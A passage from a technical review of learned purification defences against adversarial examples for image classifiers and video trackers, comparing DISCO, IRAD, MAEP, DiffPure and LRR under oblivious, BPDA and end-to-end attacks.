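The last two columns are not comparable, because AutoAttack computed its perturbations against the entire adversarially trained network but, for DISCO, against only the ordinary classifier behind the purifier. When AutoAttack also differentiates through the purifier, DISCO's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0%, so the table doesn't show that DISCO is the better defence.

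AutoAttack overstates DISCO's robustness even to other oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, at the same limit, robust accuracy was 82.99% under PGD but 64.08% under FGSM, which takes a single step. It fell to 45.49% under MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that accumulates gradients from one step to the next. Two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 73.22% and 68.82% under MI-FGSM, even though the attack targeted them directly. Cao and colleagues confirmed DISCO's weakness, reporting nearly identical figures. They also tried three newer attacks designed to transfer between classifiers, under which DISCO's robust accuracy was 50.51%, 52.76% and 65.91%.

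The likely reason is that DISCO learned what perturbations from 100 small PGD steps look like, and AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks produce similar ones. An attacker unaware of DISCO could still choose MI-FGSM, a standard attack on classifiers whose details are unknown, so the 85.56% is a poor guide even to the threat it is supposed to measure.

Ho and Vasconcelos also placed DISCO in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, again with the attack computed on the classifier alone. Robust accuracy rose from 34.96% to 50.60%, while clean accuracy barely fell, from 64.02% to 63.66%. But DISCO in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 did better, with a robust accuracy of 68.20%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was also lower with the leading adversarially trained network (70.71%) than with an ordinary one (85.56%). The perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network probably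 have a different sort of pattern, and DISCO's training pairs contained none of them.

### Little data, and transfer to other classifiers and datasets

DISCO needs few training images. On ImageNet, Ho and Vasconcelos reached a robust accuracy of 59.84% with 5,000 pairs from 100 classes, less than 0.5% of the training set. Robust accuracy rose to 67.84% with 25,000 pairs, but only another 0.36 points with 50,000. Clean accuracy stayed near 72% throughout. DISCO is also fast, taking 11 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 27 per ImageNet image on a single Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card.

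An operator can also put the same purifier in front of a classifier that was not used in its training. DISCO, trained on attacks against ResNet-18, gave the following results on CIFAR-10 with three different classifiers.

| Classifier behind DISCO | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.57% | 76.03% |
| VGG16 | 89.12% | 86.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 89.26% | 85.56% |

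Ho and Vasconcelos's conclusion that the choice of classifier has little effect holds for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was about ten points lower with ResNet-18, the network used to generate the training attacks. If DISCO had merely memorised the weaknesses of one classifier, one would expect robust accuracy to be higher with ResNet-18.

Accuracy also depends on the attack used to train the purifier. Training on BIM, an iterative attack closely related to PGD, gave 91.96% clean and 84.92% robust accuracy, while training on FGSM, a single-step attack, gave 84.07% and 77.13%.

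Transfer between datasets gives the best support for the argument from local statistics. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, used a DISCO trained on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel pictures to protect an ImageNet classifier at a limit of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 76.61% and robust accuracy 69.12%. A DISCO trained on ImageNet scored barely more, 77.54% and 70.44%, although the two datasets differ in resolution and mostly in subject. DISCO therefore learns little about particular kinds of object. It may learn how clean patches look, as the argument claims, or how PGD noise looks, which is much the same on any photograph. The weak results against FGSM and MI-FGSM suggest that much of what it learns is how PGD noise looks.

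### The training task supplies the robustness

LIIF fills in colours at any position, and it is tempting to credit this continuity for the defence. Cao and colleagues tested the idea by training the same type of implicit representation on five different tasks with CIFAR-10. Every version had to output the clean image, and only the input differed:

- an unaltered clean image (clean reconstruction)
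- a smaller copy (super-resolution)
- a copy with parts masked out (inpainting)
- a copy with random Gaussian noise
- a copy with a PGD perturbation.

They then measured each version against oblivious AutoAttack.

| Training task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reconstruction | 93.09% | 0.10% |
| Super-resolution | 93.05% | 0.20% |
| Inpainting | 93.06% | 0.16% |
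| Removing Gaussian noise | 89.75% | 24.40% |
| Removing PGD perturbations | 89.59% | 76.69% |

The first three versions are useless as defences. A network that has learned to reproduce every detail of its input also reproduces the perturbation, because it was never trained to remove faint patterns. Ho and Vasconcelos report a similar result in their appendix, where plain LIIF as a defence scored 94.85% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.22% under AutoAttack.

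Training a network to remove Gaussian noise helps somewhat. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so a network can remove much of it by smoothing. An adversarial perturbation has a structure that follows the classifier's gradient, and a smoother trained on independent noise leaves part of that structure in place. The two denoising versions have almost the same clean accuracy, but the one trained on attacks has more than three times the robust accuracy because it was trained to remove the kind of noise that attacks add.

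These figures differ from a separate comparison in the same paper, where what appears to be the same PGD-trained representation, without any shifts, scores 89.71% on clean images and 84.60% under AutoAttack. A different test classifier would explain the gap. DISCO's robust accuracy also varied with the classifier, from about 76% with ResNet-18 to 86% with WideResNet-28-10. A weaker classifier would also fit the 93% clean accuracy of the first three versions, compared with 94.85% for plain LIIF. Whatever the explanation, the differences between the tasks are so large that their ranking is hardly in doubt.

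Even the PGD-trained version doesn't restore the original pixels. Cao and colleagues found that, on attacked CIFAR-10 images, reconstruction reduced the typical error relative to the clean images only from about 6.3 to 4.0 colour steps out of 255. Other measures improved more. LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, fell from 0.077 to 0.017, and the average distance from the centre of the clean images in feature space fell from 2.91 to 1.21.

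So the purifier replaces a harmful error with a mostly harmless one that isn't much smaller. This fits the weighted-sum argument if the signs of the remaining error no longer match those of the weights. It also suggests a weakness, because an attacker who can compute gradients through the purifier can search for an input whose remaining error matches the signs of the weights again.

### Why purifiers mislabel clean images

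DISCO lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images by about 5.5 points. Its training inputs are all attacked images. Chen and Lu try to explain in three steps why clean accuracy nevertheless stays acceptable, and their argument also suggests where the loss comes from.

1. Training makes g(x + δ) ≈ x, so the purifier changes an attacked image by about −δ.
2. A clean image x differs from x + δ by at most ε in each colour value, so the purifier should change it in roughly the same way: g(x) − x ≈ −δ.
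3. The classifier therefore receives approximately x − δ, a clean image from which the purifier has subtracted a perturbation that was never there.

Testing this directly would require isolating the purifier's effect. Chen and Lu instead used a proxy with no purifier. They computed PGD perturbations for CIFAR-10 images, subtracted them from the clean images and passed the results to an ordinary ResNet-18. It labelled 89.94% correctly, close to DISCO's clean accuracy of 89.26% with WideResNet-28-10. On the clean images themselves, which are what perfect purification of attacked images would produce, it scored 95.16%. Chen and Lu conclude that training on attacked images alone can properly maintain clean accuracy, but the gap of about five points also matches the loss that DISCO causes.

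The agreement is suggestive, but the proxy can't establish the cause. The attacker chose δ to increase the loss, so in a linear classifier subtracting δ would reduce the loss and push the image further into the correct class. Accuracy fell in the test, so the result must depend on the real network's nonlinearity, and it may not carry over to the smaller, less exact corrections that DISCO makes.

Step 2 is also doubtful. It assumes that the purifier responds in nearly the same way to two inputs that are 8/255 apart, although the whole subject exists because networks often don't. An experiment in Chen and Lu's appendix shows that a purifier can in fact treat them differently. They trained one on both kinds of input, with the loss

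‖g(x + δ) − x‖₁ + ‖g(x) − x‖₁

It scored 94.74% on clean images, nearly the same as the undefended classifier's 94.78%, and 82.73% under oblivious AutoAttack. In the same comparison, DISCO scored 89.26% on clean images and 85.33% under attack.

This is better evidence about the cause than the proxy is. DISCO apparently damages clean images because it was never trained to leave them unchanged, since including them in training almost eliminates the loss of clean accuracy. The same explanation fits the Gaussian denoiser in Cao and colleagues' comparison, which lost a similar amount of clean accuracy. A network trained only on noisy images will probably remove some faint texture from clean ones too.

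The purifier with the two-part loss has 2.6 points lower robust accuracy than DISCO but 5.5 points higher clean accuracy, so its overall accuracy is higher unless more than about 68% of incoming images are adversarial. Chen and Lu describe it as falling short of DISCO, but it would be the better choice for almost any real system, provided that the attacker doesn't know about it.

The exact form of the loss matters a great deal. Chen and Lu also trained a purifier to reproduce clean images and to give matching outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Together, these objectives imply nearly the same goal as before, but robust accuracy was only 0.85%. Presumably the purifier learned to copy its input, which meets the first objective perfectly and nearly meets the second, because the two images are already so similar.

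In another of their tests, on CIFAR-100, accuracy with DISCO was higher on attacked images (76.91%) than on clean ones (69.78%). The three-step argument gives reason to expect this, since a purified attacked image should resemble the original and a purified clean image should not. The result may not be robust, though. On the same dataset, Ho and Vasconcelos reported higher accuracy on clean images (72.07%) than on attacked ones (67.93%), and Cao and colleagues found nearly the same figures.

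### A successor without the implicit function

Chen and Lu kept DISCO's idea of training on pairs of attacked and clean images but replaced the network. Their purifier, MAEP, is a masked autoencoder, a type of network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. During training, it receives an attacked image with half of its 2 × 2 pixel patches hidden and must output the clean version of both the hidden and the visible parts. After training, it receives the whole image.

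MAEP scored 92.30% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 88.73% under oblivious AutoAttack, about three points more than DISCO on each. On ImageNet it scored 77.97% and 73.94%, again ahead of DISCO. Its gains depend on learning to fill in hidden patches and to purify images at the same time. A masked autoencoder that learned these tasks one after the other, in that order, reached only 61.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

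The paper mainly compares its method with diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it with an image generator. DiffPure is the best known. Chen and Lu trained each purifier on one CIFAR dataset and tested it on both, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under oblivious AutoAttack.

| Training data → test data | DISCO | MAEP | DiffPure |
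|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 89.26% / 85.33% | 92.30% / 88.73% | 89.58% / 89.45% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 89.78% / 87.44% | 91.58% / 84.73% | 94.50% / 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 69.78% / 76.91% | 73.67% / 76.22% | 61.98% / 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 72.50% / 69.22% | 75.37% / 68.75% | 81.00% / 40.00% |

DISCO transfers best to CIFAR-10, where the version trained on CIFAR-100 did slightly better than the one trained on CIFAR-10. DiffPure lost about 20 points of robust accuracy when transferred in either direction.

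Chen and Lu attribute DiffPure's losses to its diffusion model, which pulls every image towards the pictures it was trained on. A classifier has usually trained on images with altered colours, rotations and other variations, so it can handle a wider range. DISCO and MAEP learn only to make a small correction, so they change an unfamiliar picture less. On ImageNet, MAEP typically changed pictures by 4.6 colour steps and DiffPure by 13.5.

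DiffPure's clean accuracy does not fit this explanation well. If the diffusion model shifted unfamiliar images towards the wrong dataset, clean accuracy should fall, but it rose by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100, almost to the level of the undefended classifier. A purifier that changes the image too little would probably produce this combination of high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. The round numbers also suggest a small test sample.

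The evidence from colour shifts is more direct. Chen and Lu gave ImageNet photographs the colour styles of 20 other pictures, so that a brown cat might become blue but keep its outline and texture. DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured photographs as MAEP. They also lost more accuracy under common colour corruptions. This supports the claim, at least for MAEP, that purifiers trained on pairs interfere less with unusual images.

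MAEP has no continuous representation and cannot read colours between pixels, but it outperforms DISCO in most of these tests. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' comparison of training tasks: the robustness comes from learning from attacked images, which several kinds of network can do. Chen and Lu tested MAEP only with non-adaptive attacks, so its 88.73% on CIFAR-10 can be compared with DISCO's 85.33% but doesn't show how well MAEP would withstand the end-to-end attack that reduced DISCO's score to zero.

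## A network that chooses where to sample

DISCO reads every colour at a pixel's own position, so it does not use the continuous image its implicit function provides. IRAD keeps the implicit function and adds SampleNet, a small network that selects where each output pixel takes its colour from.

### One pixel through SampleNet

IRAD produces the output pixel in row i and column j as follows.

1. The encoder computes a feature vector F for every pixel of the input image.
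2. SampleNet takes the feature vector of pixel [i,j] and the pixel's row and column, and returns two numbers, a vertical and a horizontal displacement.
3. The program adds the displacement to the pixel's position.
4. The implicit function predicts the colour at the new position from the features of the surrounding pixels.
5. The program writes this colour into row i, column j of the output.

In the notation of the resampling formula, the shift map is

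Δ[i,j] = SampleNet( F[i,j], [i,j] )

SampleNet has five layers and processes each pixel separately, so its design doesn't force neighbouring pixels to shift together. But their features come from overlapping parts of the image, so their shifts are probably more alike than independent random draws. The extra network adds little running time. Cao and colleagues measured 0.68 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for IRAD and 0.38 for DISCO.

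Shifting the sampling point also makes the implicit function blend several predictions. At a shift of half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, four predictions have equal weight, and any errors they don't share partly cancel.

### Two training stages and two accounts of the loss

IRAD is trained on the same kind of pairs as DISCO, made with 100 steps of PGD against a ResNet-18 at a limit of 8/255. For ImageNet, Cao and colleagues used 50 photographs from each class.

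The first stage trains the encoder and the colour network as in DISCO, with the L1 loss. The second stage freezes both and trains only SampleNet.

The paper gives two different accounts of the loss in the second stage. In the main text, Cao and colleagues write that SampleNet uses the adversarial denoising loss, which compares the output's colours with those of the clean image. In the appendix, they describe a cross-entropy loss on the classifier's predictions for both clean and attacked images. If f is the classifier and g the whole purifier, that amounts to

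L( f(g(x)), y ) + L( f(g(x + δ)), y )

With the denoising loss, SampleNet can be trained without labels or a classifier, and a shift is rewarded only if it brings a colour closer to the original. Cross-entropy requires training SampleNet through a classifier, which would make it partly an extension of that classifier, because the loss rewards shifts that make the correct label more likely even if the picture looks no more like the original.

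The choice of loss function also affects how to interpret SampleNet's clean accuracy. In Chen and Lu's experiment, described in the previous section, adding clean images to a purifier's training almost eliminated its drop in clean accuracy. If SampleNet also trained on clean images, any gain in clean accuracy could come from the training data rather than the ability to move pixels.

The cross-entropy account seems more likely to describe the real experiments because it gives specific learning rates and batch sizes for each dataset. Cao and colleagues released trained models and test scripts, but the instructions cover only testing, so they don't show which account is correct.

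### Accuracy against oblivious AutoAttack

IRAD had the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets in Cao and colleagues' main comparison. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the attack computed against the classifier alone. The perturbation limit was 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10 for the two CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The team had no pretrained DiffPure model for CIFAR-100.

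| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.77% / 0% | 81.66% / 3.48% | 76.72% / 0% |
| DISCO | 89.25% / 85.63% | 72.58% / 68.52% | 72.66% / 68.26% |
| DiffPure | 89.67% / 87.54% | – | 68.28% / 68.04% |
| IRAD | 91.70% / 89.72% | 76.01% / 72.49% | 72.14% / 71.60% |

On the CIFAR datasets, IRAD scores between two and four points higher than DISCO on each measure. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy is slightly lower than DISCO's. IRAD's processing reduces accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 4.6 points, and an attacker who does not know about IRAD reduces it by only another half a point.

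These figures have the same limitation as DISCO's: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 0% under an end-to-end attack, which the next section examines.

### Other classifiers, datasets and attacks

IRAD also works with classifiers that were not used to train it. When it resampled CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-34, VGG16 or the larger WideResNet-70-16, clean accuracy was between 91.2% and 93.2%, and robust accuracy was between 88.8% and 91.7%. This comparison does not include ResNet-18, the classifier on which DISCO performed worst.

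Transfer between datasets is less even. A version of IRAD trained on CIFAR-100 reached 88.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a point below the version trained on CIFAR-10. In the other direction, the CIFAR-10 version scored 67.14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.49% for the version trained on CIFAR-100. Cao and colleagues call these results comparable, although the second gap is more than five points. DISCO scored 69.22% in the same transfer in Chen and Lu's tests, so the learned shifts don't seem to help here. If SampleNet learned from the labels of ten classes, its shifts may suit those classes better than a hundred others.

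IRAD and DISCO differ most on attacks whose perturbations are unlike those in the training pairs. Each cell below gives DISCO's robust accuracy followed by IRAD's. VMI-FGSM and Admix are newer attacks, designed to transfer from one classifier to another.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.27% / 89.94% | 71.25% / 74.12% | 66.28% / 71.10% |
| FGSM | 64.15% / 92.11% | 46.38% / 69.36% | 56.00% / 74.50% |
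| MI-FGSM | 45.40% / 82.51% | 35.38% / 52.09% | 52.66% / 69.50% |
| VMI-FGSM | 50.51% / 86.22% | – | 52.98% / 71.35% |
| Admix | 65.91% / 82.39% | – | 42.74% / 63.80% |

DISCO seems to have learned mainly what PGD noise looks like, and on this evidence IRAD learned something broader from similar training pairs. But IRAD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 52.09% under MI-FGSM, 17 points below the next lowest of the ten attacks tested, though Cao and colleagues describe it as slightly lower than under other attacks.

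Under FGSM, IRAD labels attacked images more accurately than clean ones, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet. The likely reason, as with DISCO, is that IRAD's reconstruction stage was trained only on attacked images.

### How much the learned shifts add

Cao and colleagues replaced SampleNet with simpler shift maps and the implicit function with ordinary interpolation. All results are for CIFAR-10 under oblivious AutoAttack at 8/255.

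| Reconstruction | Shifts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit function | None | 89.71% | 84.60% |
| Implicit function | Fixed, 1.5 pixels | 53.52% | 47.55% |
| Implicit function | Random, 0 to 1.5 pixels | 82.19% | 77.90% |
| Implicit function | SampleNet | 91.70% | 89.72% |
| Bilinear | SampleNet | 92.61% | 79.20% |
| Nearest neighbour | SampleNet | 93.46% | 0.96% |

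The implicit function provides most of the robustness even without shifting the sampling positions. SampleNet adds 5.1 points of robust accuracy and 2.0 points of clean accuracy, which removes about a third of the errors on attacked images and a fifth of those on clean ones. Fixed and random shifts lower both accuracies, so shifting the positions helps only when the shifts are learned.

The implicit function's figures for fixed and random shifts look odd next to those for bilinear interpolation, where random shifts lowered clean accuracy far more than the fixed shift did because they make outlines ragged. With the implicit function the order is reversed, although random shifts should damage outlines just as much. The two rows may have been swapped by mistake. Alternatively, the implicit function, which learned mostly at pixel centres, may do badly at the halfway points where a shift of 1.5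 pixels always lands. That would explain the poor result for the fixed shift, but not the good one for random shifts.

The baseline accuracy without shifts, 84.60%, is 7.9 points higher than the 76.69% in the same paper's comparison of training tasks. That difference is larger than the 5.1 points gained with SampleNet. If the cause is a different test classifier, as the previous section suggested, the ablation probably still used one classifier throughout, which would make the 5.1-point gain a fair comparison in that respect.

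The comparison is less fair in another respect, because the version with SampleNet had a second stage of training, perhaps with labels and clean images, and the version without shifts did not. A better control would give the same extra training to a network of the same size that adjusts colours directly, without any shifts. Without that control, the ablation can't separate the benefit of displacement from the benefit of more training.

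### Learned shifts with plain interpolation

The bilinear interpolation result is in some ways the most informative. Every output pixel is a weighted average of at most four input pixels, and no network generates new colours. Yet robust accuracy rises from 0% to 79.20%, while clean accuracy falls by only 2.2 points. The fixed bilinear shift reached 42.30% robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points.

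This is probably because SampleNet can choose a shift direction that suits each pixel, while a fixed shift uses the same direction everywhere. A bilinear shift of half a pixel blurs the image by averaging two neighbours, and the direction determines which two. Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area of 50 from a bright area of 200, and an attacker has added +8 and −8 alternately down the last dark column, so that a pixel of 58 sits directly above one of 42. At the upper pixel, a shift of half a pixel to the right averages 58 with 200 and gives 129, which blurs the edge. A shift of half a pixel downwards averages 58 with 42 and gives 50, which removes the perturbation and keeps the edge sharp.

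SampleNet uses image features to choose where to sample. Interpolation produces no features, so Cao and colleagues took them from IRAD's encoder, which had already been trained on attacked images. The 79.20% therefore reflects both the encoder's features and the sampling geometry.

Nearest-neighbour sampling gains almost nothing from SampleNet. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its being limited to colours already present in the image. But random nearest-neighbour shifts have the same limit and restored the correct label for 26.27% of attacked images, so this can't be the full explanation. The main obstacle may be training. A slightly different shift usually copies the same pixel, so the gradient of the output with respect to the shift is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary training therefore has no gradient to use for improving SampleNet's choice of shifts.

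### Restored content or a trained correction

Cao and colleagues believe that SampleNet helps recover the image's semantic information, meaning the content that identifies the object. A more modest reading is that SampleNet is trained to shift the sampling points so that the classifier's output moves back toward the correct answer, for perturbations similar to those seen in training.

They support their view with two measurements inside the classifier. The first is the average distance from the centre of the clean images in feature space, over 100 images of one class. Reconstruction alone reduced it from 2.91 to 1.21, and SampleNet reduced it further, to 0.75. The second is the similarity to the clean image's decision path, which describes how the classifier's internal units contribute to its answer. This similarity was 0.548 for attacked images, 0.9915 after reconstruction and 0.9987 with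 SampleNet.

Both measurements are consistent with either reading. A network trained with cross-entropy to help the classifier find the correct label will tend to bring the classifier's features closer to those of clean images, whether or not it restores anything in the picture. The distances are also hard to interpret without knowing how far clean images lie from their own centre. If that distance is greater than 0.75, IRAD has moved its images closer to the class average than clean images are, which would be a distortion.

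Measurements on the pixels would be more useful. The team took several, but only for the reconstruction without SampleNet. This reconstruction reduced the error in high frequencies by 32% and in low frequencies by 19%, and raised SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, from 0.9936 to 0.9973. The team did not measure whether the shifts bring the pixels closer to the clean image. The shifts may well move the pixels further from it, since moving a reading point displaces detail that was in the right place.

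IRAD's results against unfamiliar attacks are the best evidence for the first reading, or at least against a narrow version of the second. Its accuracy under MI-FGSM is 83%, compared with 45% for DISCO, and a correction tuned to PGD noise should not produce that gain. But fixed and random shifts fail, which counts against the idea that resampling naturally preserves content and disrupts perturbations. Overall, IRAD's shifts look like a trained correction that generalises well to attacks on the classifier alone.

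### Pixel displacement as an attack

Moving pixels can also fool a classifier. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack called stAdv that leaves the colours alone and searches for a harmful shift map. It resamples the image with bilinear interpolation, which is differentiable with respect to the shifts, so the attacker can use gradients to find them. If Δ is the shift map, the attack minimises

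L_adv(x, Δ) + τ · L_flow(Δ)

The first term is small when the classifier returns the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth distortions over ragged ones. The constant τ, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the balance between the two terms.

On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled a ResNet-32 on 99.56% of images and a wide ResNet-34 on 98.84%. The distortions were hard to see. In a study, 93 participants viewed an original ImageNet-style photograph and its attacked version side by side for two seconds per trial. They picked the attacked version as more realistic in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

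A limit on colour changes, such as 8/255, doesn't describe this attack. At an edge where neighbouring pixels have values of 50 and 200, sampling a tenth of a pixel to one side changes the value by 15, almost twice that limit, although the edge has hardly moved. The shifts that Xiao and colleagues found were largest near edges.

This may be why adversarial training, which usually prepares a network for small colour changes, gave less protection against stAdv. Against a ResNet-32 trained with PGD, stAdv succeeded on 49.19% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 22.8% for FGSM and 21.4% for C&W. With a 3 × 3 averaging filter, 45% to 50% of the stAdv images were classified correctly when the attacker ignored the filter. When the team added the filter to the network and attacked both together, the success rate was nearly 100%.

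Later attacks extended the idea. According to the related-work survey in *STBA* (2024), one combined displacement with colour changes to build universal perturbations, which each work on many images, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Others applied the displacement to an image's brightness and colour channels, or to the internal code of a generative model.

stAdv shows that tiny pixel displacements can change a classifier's prediction almost at will. IRAD's SampleNet, if trained with cross-entropy, could plausibly use the same effect to push predictions towards the correct label without restoring the image. SampleNet also computes its shifts from the attacked image, so an attacker who can influence its features can influence where it moves the pixels, and may be able to make it distort the image harmfully.

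### Learned resampling in video

*LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) applies learned resampling to visual tracking. A tracker receives a picture of an object, cropped from the first frame of a video, and must find that object in every later frame. An attacker perturbs the incoming frames to make the tracker lose the object.

LRR has two parts. The first, STIR, extends the implicit function to time. It returns a colour for any position in the current frame, using features from that frame and the four before it. To save computation, it first combines neighbouring pixels within the frames and then combines the results across time.

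The second part, the counterpart of SampleNet, predicts a shift for each pixel from the pixel's features and a text description of the object. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, supplies the description by choosing the category name that best fits the cropped picture.

Both parts were trained on about 490,000 short sequences attacked with FGSM, using only the L1 loss. LRR therefore shows what learned shifts can do when the model is trained only to recover clean pixels, with no classifier or tracker in the loss.

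The table gives the precision of a tracker called SiamRPN++ on OTB100, a collection of 100 videos. Precision is the percentage of frames in which the tracker places the object close to its true position. The four attacks target only the tracker.

| Defence | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Shrink to 60% and enlarge | 85.4 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
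| DISCO | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| STIR, one frame | 86.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| STIR, five frames | 88.1 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| STIR with shifts, no text | 88.1 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| LRR (STIR with shifts and text) | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Averaged over the four attacks, using five frames instead of one adds about 3 points. Predicting shifts from pixel features alone adds 0.2 points, and also using the text adds another 1.7. With a smaller version of the tracker, predicting shifts without the text adds 0.7 points.

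The version without text most closely matches SampleNet, and its gain is far smaller than the 5.1 points SampleNet added on CIFAR-10. Tracking is a different task, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that learned shifts do little when they can only help by restoring pixels, and that much of SampleNet's gain came from the cross-entropy loss.

The extra frames help more, and they add new information because each is another real photograph of the scene. A defence for single images can only approximate this. The attacker has perturbed the earlier frames too, but not in exactly the same way.

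It is harder to say why the text helps. Chen and colleagues argue that it keeps the resampled frame consistent with the object being tracked. But the L1 loss doesn't reward that consistency, and they saw no clear benefit when they added a loss term that did.

LRR also gave good results on other video collections. On UAV123, a set of 123 videos filmed from drones, the paper reports a relative improvement of around 90% under attack. This figure appears to be an average of separate percentage gains, and one extreme case, a rise from 22.5 to 79.0, inflates it. Averaged over both versions of the tracker and all four attacks, precision rose from 46 to 78, close to the undefended tracker's 80 on clean video. On TrackingNet, which has 511 videos, precision under RTAA rose from 13.9 to 65.7.

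With LRR, precision was sometimes higher on attacked video than on clean video, as with IRAD under FGSM. On OTB100, it was 89.4 under CSA and 87.8 without an attack. Like IRAD, LRR was trained only on attacked inputs.

LRR takes 39 milliseconds per frame, or about 25 frames per second, because it processes only the region where the tracker is searching. STIR alone takes 34 milliseconds. DiffPure with 50 diffusion steps took 3.4 seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video. It was also much less effective against RTAA, reaching a precision of only 54.2.

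## Adaptive attacks on learned resampling

With DISCO and IRAD, the classifier correctly labels 86% and 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, respectively, when the attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the purifier must find changes to the original pixels that still mislead the classifier after purification. This requires a gradient through the purifier, which the attacker can compute exactly or approximate. The published robustness of learned resampling depends almost entirely on which method the evaluator chose.

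### The exact gradient and the shortcut

Let g be the purifier, f the classifier and z = g(x) the purified image. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y)

J is the Jacobian of g, a table of how fast each output value changes as each input value changes. The last factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified pixels. Multiplying it by Jᵀ (J with its rows and columns swapped) gives the gradient with respect to the original pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, J has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, but the attacker doesn't have to construct it, because neural network training software computes the product directly.

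Some purifiers have no useful Jacobian. Rounding colours to 16 levels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues devised BPDA for such cases. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass and uses the slope of a smoother, similar function on the backward pass. Since a purifier should return nearly the same image that it received, the usual stand-in is the identity function, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix. The formula then shortens to

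∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y)

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient on the result, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. When the team replaced it with a stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

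DISCO and IRAD consist of ordinary differentiable layers, so an attacker does not need BPDA's gradient approximation. Both teams nevertheless used BPDA to test their defences against an attacker who knows about them.

### How the identity can mislead

The identity function's output resembles a purifier's, but an attack depends on slopes. A good purifier returns almost the same image with or without a faint perturbation, so its slope for that perturbation is close to zero. The identity passes the perturbation on in full, so its slope is one. It therefore becomes a worse approximation of the purifier's slope for a pattern as the purifier gets better at removing that pattern.

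A purifier might replace both pixels of a two-pixel image with their average, much as a half-pixel bilinear shift does. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified pixels is (1, −0.8), the attacker wants to brighten the first purified pixel and darken the second.

BPDA applies this gradient directly to the original pixels. A sign step adds (ε, −ε), which leaves the average unchanged, and therefore the purified image too. Each later step computes the same gradient from the same purified image and again leaves it unchanged. The attack therefore fails however many steps it runs, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

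The exact calculation includes the Jacobian, whose four entries are all 0.5. For each pixel it gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1

The true gradient is therefore (0.1, 0.1). A sign step now adds (ε, ε), which averaging leaves unchanged, and raises the loss by 1 × ε − 0.8 × ε = 0.2ε.

The averaging does provide some protection, though BPDA makes it look like complete immunity. Without the averaging, the step (ε, −ε) would have raised the loss by 1.8ε, nine times as much.

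### What the two attacks did to DISCO and IRAD

Cao and colleagues tested a range of defences with BPDA. The table compares robust accuracy under BPDA and under oblivious AutoAttack. STL is an older defence that rebuilds the image from a learned set of small patterns.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, oblivious | CIFAR-10, BPDA | ImageNet, oblivious | ImageNet, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit reduction | 1.05% | 0.40% | 1.88% | 0.00% |
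| JPEG | 50.79% | 5.50% | 33.96% | 0.04% |
| Median filter | 42.54% | 25.12% | 17.59% | 0.02% |
| STL | 57.48% | 2.10% | 32.88% | 0.02% |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.86% | 34.81% | 19.81% | 27.92% |
| DISCO | 85.63% | 22.60% | 68.26% | 0.34% |
| IRAD | 89.72% | 74.32% | 71.60% | 71.12% |

DISCO and IRAD both scored 0% on CIFAR-10 when Cao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the purifier and the classifier together, with exact gradients. The earlier figures had made IRAD look like a strong defence even against an informed attacker.

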